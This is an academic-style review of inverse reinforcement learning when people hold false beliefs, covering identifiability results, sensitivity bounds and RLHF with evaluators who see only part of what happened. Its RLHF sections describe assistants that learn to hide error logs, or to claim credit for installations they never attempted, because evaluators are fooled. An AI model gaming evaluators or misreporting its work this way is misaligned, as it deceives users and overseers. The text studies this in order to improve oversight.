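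Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study people who can see the state of the world but are wrong about what their actions will do, such as a driver who underestimates how far a car will skid on ice. To avoid inferring beliefs and rewards at once, they first watch a person do tasks with known rewards and look for the internal model that best explains the person's actions. They then use this model to infer what the person wants in a new task.

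A single known task is not enough for the first step. If the person is trying to reach a particular square on a grid, an internal model in which every action leads straight to that square explains anything the person does. Using several tasks with different goals rules this out, because the same internal model must explain the behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues can also require the internal model to resemble the real world, by assuming that the person confuses one action with another but never expects an impossible result.

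Reddy and colleagues tested inferring rewards from simulated agents in a grid world. Standard IRL, which assumed that the agents understood the grid, inferred the wrong rewards. Learning the agents' internal model first and then using it in IRL recovered the rewards accurately. A method that learned the rewards and the internal model at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method. They add that their algorithm for learning the internal model could in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct model is then usually too hard to find.

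They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the internal model that best explained their actions was a slower version of the game. A program then used this model to guess where each player was trying to go, and fired the thrusters that would actually take the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

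This is evidence that the internal model was useful, but the experiment did not test whether the model helps to infer what people want. The result also does not prove that the players had false beliefs. A player who understands the game but reacts slowly might play as if the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know how the world works but plan with a simplified model because the full one is too demanding.

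### The impossibility argument

The researchers in these studies assume a good deal about how the agent reasons. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without such assumptions. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which maps any reward function to a policy. The planner includes everything that determines how the agent acts on its reward function, such as false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. To give the observer the best possible chance, they assume it knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π. The observer must then find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

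For every reward function R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns the demonstrator's policy π, so the policy alone rules out no reward function. This is worse than the ambiguity from reward shaping, which an observer can reduce by watching the agent in other environments. A wrong guess can also lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues: for any policy an AI system follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible across all policies and reward functions.

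A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not rule out three absurd ones:

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | It wants to do exactly what it does |
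| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | It always does what it likes least |

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits can also produce π with one extra step, which is to run the planner on the reward function. A few more lines then turn π into any row of the table. Each absurd explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one.

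A similar argument applies to the true explanation. If the true planner and reward function are p and R, the observer can reverse the sign of every reward and pair the result with a planner that reverses the signs back before doing what p does. This pair produces the same policy, and the two reversals add almost nothing to the length of the program. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite.

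These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the operations in the argument, such as reversing a reward, have short programs.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the size of each bias in each situation. For example, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so the policy alone does not determine these details. If this conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations. Even if it is wrong, the reasonable explanation is only about as simple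 as the others, so simplicity does not single it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann give one example that involves only beliefs and rewards. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which he can beat only if he holds one particular pair of cards. He has been betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want to win his money and have calculated that he is unlikely to hold those two cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice an observer could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. This would remove the doubt about her beliefs and show which reward she has, but only if the observer also assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

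Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few modest assumptions about the planner and the reward will be enough to infer the rest from data. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. The theorem allows planners that are implausible as models of a person, and excluding them is a much weaker step than assuming perfect rationality. But excluding them is not enough. Both agents in the reweighting argument above update their beliefs correctly and choose the best policy, and the observer still cannot separate their beliefs from their rewards.

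### Counting the unknowns

Economists reach a similar conclusion by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of quantities that can be learned from behaviour. For example, an agent might see which of two states it is in and choose among three actions with some randomness. It has six rewards, one for each pair of state and action. Its beliefs about what each action does in each state add six more unknowns, one for each pair, because the probabilities of the two possible next states add up to one. The discount factor brings the total to 13. The agent's behaviour provides only four numbers, two for each state, because the probabilities of the three actions add up to one.

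The previous section's assumptions close this gap. Correct beliefs remove six unknowns, a known discount factor removes one, and fixing the reward of one action in each state removes two.

Rawat and Rust point out that some newer IRL methods still assume the agent's beliefs are correct, even though they use recorded transitions directly and never estimate the transition probabilities. These methods treat what happened after each action as what the agent expected to happen.

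An observer who already knows the rewards can try to infer the beliefs instead. In the example, an observer who knows the rewards and the discount factor must infer six unknown beliefs from four numbers, and so still has to restrict what the agent might believe. Rawat and Rust cite professional tennis as a case where inferring beliefs is feasible, because it is reasonable to assume a server wants to win the game.

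In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied how top players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. They estimated how likely each serve was to land in and to win the point, then calculated the best strategy. That strategy would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92%, if Djokovic did not adapt. They then looked for beliefs about the serves that would make the players' actual choices sensible. They concluded that the players chose badly mainly because they misjudged their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than because they acted poorly on their beliefs.

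The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the players are assumed to plan, whether to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. The whole-game model, which uses the seemingly obvious reward, fitted best for only one of ten pairings and usually made the players look far too pessimistic. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Roger Federer, but under this model his choices made sense only if he expected to win about 64%. Models of players who think only about the current point or serve fitted best in seven pairings and implied beliefs much closer to the players' real chances.

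## How errors about human beliefs distort learned rewards

Observers rarely know a person's exact beliefs. Even for tennis players, whose goal is obvious, the inferred beliefs depended on how far ahead the players planned. More accurate models of people will steadily improve the inferred rewards if small mistakes about beliefs cause only small reward errors. But if small mistakes can cause large errors, even a nearly correct model may lead to badly wrong rewards.

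### Small mistakes about a demonstrator

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their observer assumes a model of how a person with reward parameters θ acts, and picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the person's actions, where p is an action's real probability and q is the probability the model assigns to it.

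If actions are continuous, then for any assumed model and any record, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose θ is far from the inferred one. Suppose people pick a number between 0 and 1, and those with a higher θ prefer higher numbers. The observer records one choice close to 1 and infers a high θ. But people with θ below 0.001 might be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around the recorded one. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never pick a number in it, so the model describes them almost perfectly. Yet the recorded choice is much better evidence for a θ below 0.001 than for a high one. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the model's error would have to fall exactly on the recorded choices.

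The encouraging result is a bound:

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̂ is the inferred value, and D is the KL divergence averaged over the states the person visits. The bound requires that a single θ fits the data best and that the real and assumed policies are both strongly log-concave. Strongly log-concave means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, once a rising θ has made an action less likely, a further rise can't make it more likely again. This seems natural for someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

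For a person with wrong beliefs about what actions do, they show that D, the divergence between the person's behavior and the model of it, is at most 2A·R_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in the person's transition probabilities. Here A is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor, and the error for an action is the sum of the absolute differences in its outcome probabilities. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000. Moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another is an error of 0.02, so the bound allows D to be as large as 20. Someone who always takes the same action has a divergence of 1.6 from a model that picks among the five at random. The bound shows that D goes to zero as the transition error does, but it may be too loose to be useful when that error is merely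 small.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring than the bound. In three grid mazes, simulated demonstrators could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or risk getting trapped in lava on the way to a goal worth an unknown amount more. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time, but the demonstrators thought this happened less often. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew smoothly with the divergence. It also grew smoothly in a version of Lunar Lander where simulated pilots misjudged their thrusters and the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad.

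They also trained a program to imitate ten human players, who tended to crash because they did not allow enough for gravity. As they moved the observer's model from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred position fell. But the reward in each experiment had only one unknown number, so there were few ways to mistake a false belief for a different set of preferences.

### Which mistakes are harmless

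Skalse and Abate ask which mistakes an observer can afford to make. Let f be the observer's model and g the person's real way of behaving, each a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees g(R) and infers some R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- R̂ is always equivalent to R for the observer's purpose. For example, the two might need to have the same optimal policies.
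- Every policy that g can produce is also possible under f.
- If people did behave as f describes, any ambiguity left in the reward would not matter for the observer's purpose.
- f and g are different.

To distinguish small errors from large ones, a second version of the definition replaces equivalence with a distance of at most ε.

Misjudging how noisy someone's choices are can be harmless. Suppose a person takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the action's value under the best policy. If β is 1 but the observer assumes it is 2, the observer infers rewards half as large as the real ones. The halved rewards have the same optimal policies as the real ones.

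Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error about the transition function or the discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, a person can bet on a coin or walk away for a reward of 0. They think the coin is fair, but it lands heads 51% of the time. If heads is worth 1,000 to them and tails −1,000, they are indifferent. They are also indifferent if the values are swapped, so they behave the same way in both cases. At the true odds, however, the bet is worth 20 in the first case and −20 in the second.

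An observer who thinks the person knows the odds must infer the same reward function in both cases. If the two true reward functions are a distance d apart, the inferred one is at least d/2 from one of them. A smaller mistake can cause the same problem. If the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, stakes of 10,000 produce the same values of 20 and −20. Whenever the person's transition probabilities differ from the ones the observer assumes, some rewards for the possible outcomes create this problem.

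The two lines of work are compatible because Hong and colleagues' bound covers cases where behaviour identifies the reward, while Skalse and Abate's definition covers every possible reward function, including ones that may be rare. The coin example fails Hong and colleagues' first condition because the size of the stakes does not affect what the person does, so no single value fits the data best.

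They also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the numerical distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate criticise this measure because numerically close reward functions can lead to very different behaviour, as Choi and Kim's made-up reward function did. They also object that nobody knows how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when it does not apply could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it. Human values involve many unknowns, so an observer has little reason to assume the conditions hold for them.

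### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train language models. Human evaluators compare two examples of an AI system's behaviour and choose the one they think is better. An algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, and the developer trains the system to earn a high reward. Here the algorithm is the observer, and the evaluators' choices are the behaviour from which it infers the reward.

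Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model evaluators who cannot see everything the system did. Let s be the true sequence of states, G(s) its return, or total discounted reward, and o what the evaluator sees. The evaluator has a belief B(s | o) about what happened, and expects a return of

Ḡ(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s).

They prefer o to o′ with probability

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β[Ḡ(o) − Ḡ(o′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

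In one example, an AI assistant installs a driver and then tries to install a program that needs it. The evaluator sees only a log. If stopping after the driver has a return of 0, a failed installation has a return of −5. The assistant can also hide the error message, which makes a failure worse for the user, say −6, but leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. If the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that such a log hides a failure, the log's expected return is 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers this log to one with an error message with probability σ(−1.2 + 5), or about 98%. An evaluator who could see everything would prefer the failure with the visible error message to the hidden failure 73% of the time.

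Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements of what really happened. It therefore assigns a hidden failure a return of −1.2, and the trained assistant hides its errors. With these numbers, the assistant gains by hiding errors unless the evaluator thinks that more than five in six such logs hide a failure.

In a second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The assistant can instead produce a detailed log, which the user finds annoying. Suppose that an attempt succeeds 80% of the time, that success is worth 5, or 4 with the detailed log, and that failure is worth −1. The best policy depends on how likely the evaluator thinks it is that a silent log means success:

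| Policy | True return | Apparent return if the evaluator thinks 30% | Apparent return if the evaluator thinks 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy with the default log | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Install NumPy with the detailed log | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Stop after Python | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

An optimistic evaluator teaches the assistant to stop and take credit for work it did not do. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs when the evaluator overestimates the policy's return by more than they overestimate a reference policy's, and the policy looks at least as good to them as the reference. A sceptical evaluator teaches the assistant to produce the detailed log, although the user would rather not have it. This is overjustification, which occurs when the evaluator underestimates the policy's return by less than they underestimate the reference policy's, but the policy's true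 return is lower.

A policy's apparent return is its true return, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. If a policy is truly worse than another but looks at least as good, its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller. Lang and colleagues use this to prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, any suboptimal policy that standard RLHF selects shows, relative to the best policy, deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The AI system need not intend to deceive, because training selects for apparent return.

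These are small theoretical examples, but *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) points to real cases. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded it for staying in front of the ball, because this looked like a grasp. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that language models could mislead evaluators with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

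An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI system behaves would judge each policy correctly on average. But training changes the system's behavior, so evaluators' beliefs that were accurate at the start may become wrong.

### What stays unknown when the evaluator's beliefs are known

If the training algorithm knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, it can use unlimited comparisons to determine every expected return Ḡ(o), up to a constant that does not affect the choice of policy. It must then infer the return G(s) of each true sequence of states from these expected returns. Lang and colleagues show that it can't detect an error in G that comes from some assignment of rewards to states and averages to zero under every belief the evaluator might form. In their notation, these errors make up ker B ∩ im Γ, where B is the table of beliefs and Γ turns rewards into returns.

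In the NumPy example, only a zero error has both properties, so an algorithm given the evaluator's beliefs can recover the true returns and learn to install NumPy quietly. The problem remains in the driver example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant turned off error messages. If the evaluator thinks it did so in 20% of successful installations, adding 40 to the reward for those and subtracting 10 from the reward for the rest leaves the average unchanged, because 0.2 × 40 = 0.8 × 10. The algorithm could therefore infer that people want the assistant to turn off error messages.

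Lang and colleagues also prove that if no such ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, though how small they have to be depends on the case. In the NumPy example, an evaluator who thinks a silent log means success with probability 0.3 gives that log an expected return of 1.5. If the algorithm assumes 0.33, it infers that success is worth 1.5/0.33, or about 4.5 instead of 5. If the evaluator's probability is actually 0.03 and the algorithm assumes 0.06, it infers 2.5. The same error of three percentage points distorts the inferred reward much more when the evaluator's choices carry little information about success.

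### Modelling what evaluators believe

Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's belief as a list of features the evaluator thinks are present, such as "this code is valid" or "this code has a security hole". They do this because nobody could write down the evaluator's probabilities for every possible sequence of events, and people probably do not think that way. The true return is a weighted sum of the features actually present, and the evaluator's rating is the sum with the same weights over the features they believe are present.

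If evaluators never notice security holes, their ratings contain no information about how much they mind the holes, and an algorithm could infer that they like them. One noticed hole can be enough to provide the missing information. Suppose an evaluator rates valid code 3 and valid code with a noticed hole −2. The hole then has a weight of −5. If the evaluator rates another program 3 because they missed its hole, the algorithm can correct the rating to −2, provided it knows that the hole is there and that the evaluator missed it.

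The algorithm does not need an exact model of the evaluator. Lang and Forré prove that a more general model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows, and if the ratings then leave only one possible return function. Meeting the first condition can make the second harder to meet, because a more general model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

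They propose to build such a model from a large AI model. The AI model's internal representation of what really happened would supply the true features, and a second version of the AI model would supply the features that the evaluator perceives. Developers might create this second version by prompting the AI model to think like a typical evaluator, or by using a less capable copy from earlier in its training. They would fit the weights to the ratings using the perceived features, then apply those weights to the true features.

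Lang and Forré did not test this proposal, and they call imitating the evaluator's beliefs its most speculative part. A model may write like a person who has missed a security hole while still representing the hole internally. The proposal also requires an AI model that understands what happened better than the evaluators do, and evaluators who notice each kind of important problem at least some of the time. The theory does not yet cover models that are only approximately right.

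Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, do calculate the effect of an approximate model, but for a different kind of mistake. Their learning algorithm cannot see the true states either. It estimates a POMDP from data, uses it to reconstruct beliefs from each recorded history, and fits a reward function to people's comparisons. Errors in the POMDP cause errors in the beliefs, which distort the features of each history and then the reward. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the final error is at most about

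a·√(d/N) + b·√ε,

where N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of reward features and ε bounds the average error in the beliefs. More comparisons shrink the first term but do not directly shrink the second. To halve the second term, the algorithm needs beliefs that are about four times as accurate.

The multipliers a and b can be enormous because they grow exponentially with the largest total reward a history can have. If that total is 5, they include a factor of about 22,000. The proof also requires the hidden state to change often enough for old errors to fade. Under Zolnouri and Cayci's condition, a tiger whose growls are 85% reliable would have to switch doors with a probability of at least 34% at every step. The standard Tiger problem does not meet this condition, because the tiger stays put while the agent listens. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too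 strict, and their experiments use only synthetic data.

A more basic limit is that their evaluators judge each history by the beliefs that the true POMDP implies. They therefore satisfy the correct-belief assumption, and only the algorithm makes mistakes. The last part of the proof depends only on the gap between the evaluators' beliefs and the algorithm's reconstruction of them, so in principle it could also cover mistaken evaluators if that gap were first shown to be small.

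### When the demonstrator is an AI system

People also try to predict what AI systems will do by observing them, and these systems may have mistaken beliefs too. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a system acts on an internal model of the world that the observer does not know. They derive bounds on what its past behaviour reveals about how it will act in a new environment.

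For example, suppose a delivery robot has driven only in dry weather and has always taken the river road. It may or may not believe that the road floods when it rains. Either belief fits its record, so even an observer who knows that the robot only wants to arrive on time cannot tell from it which road the robot will take in the rain.
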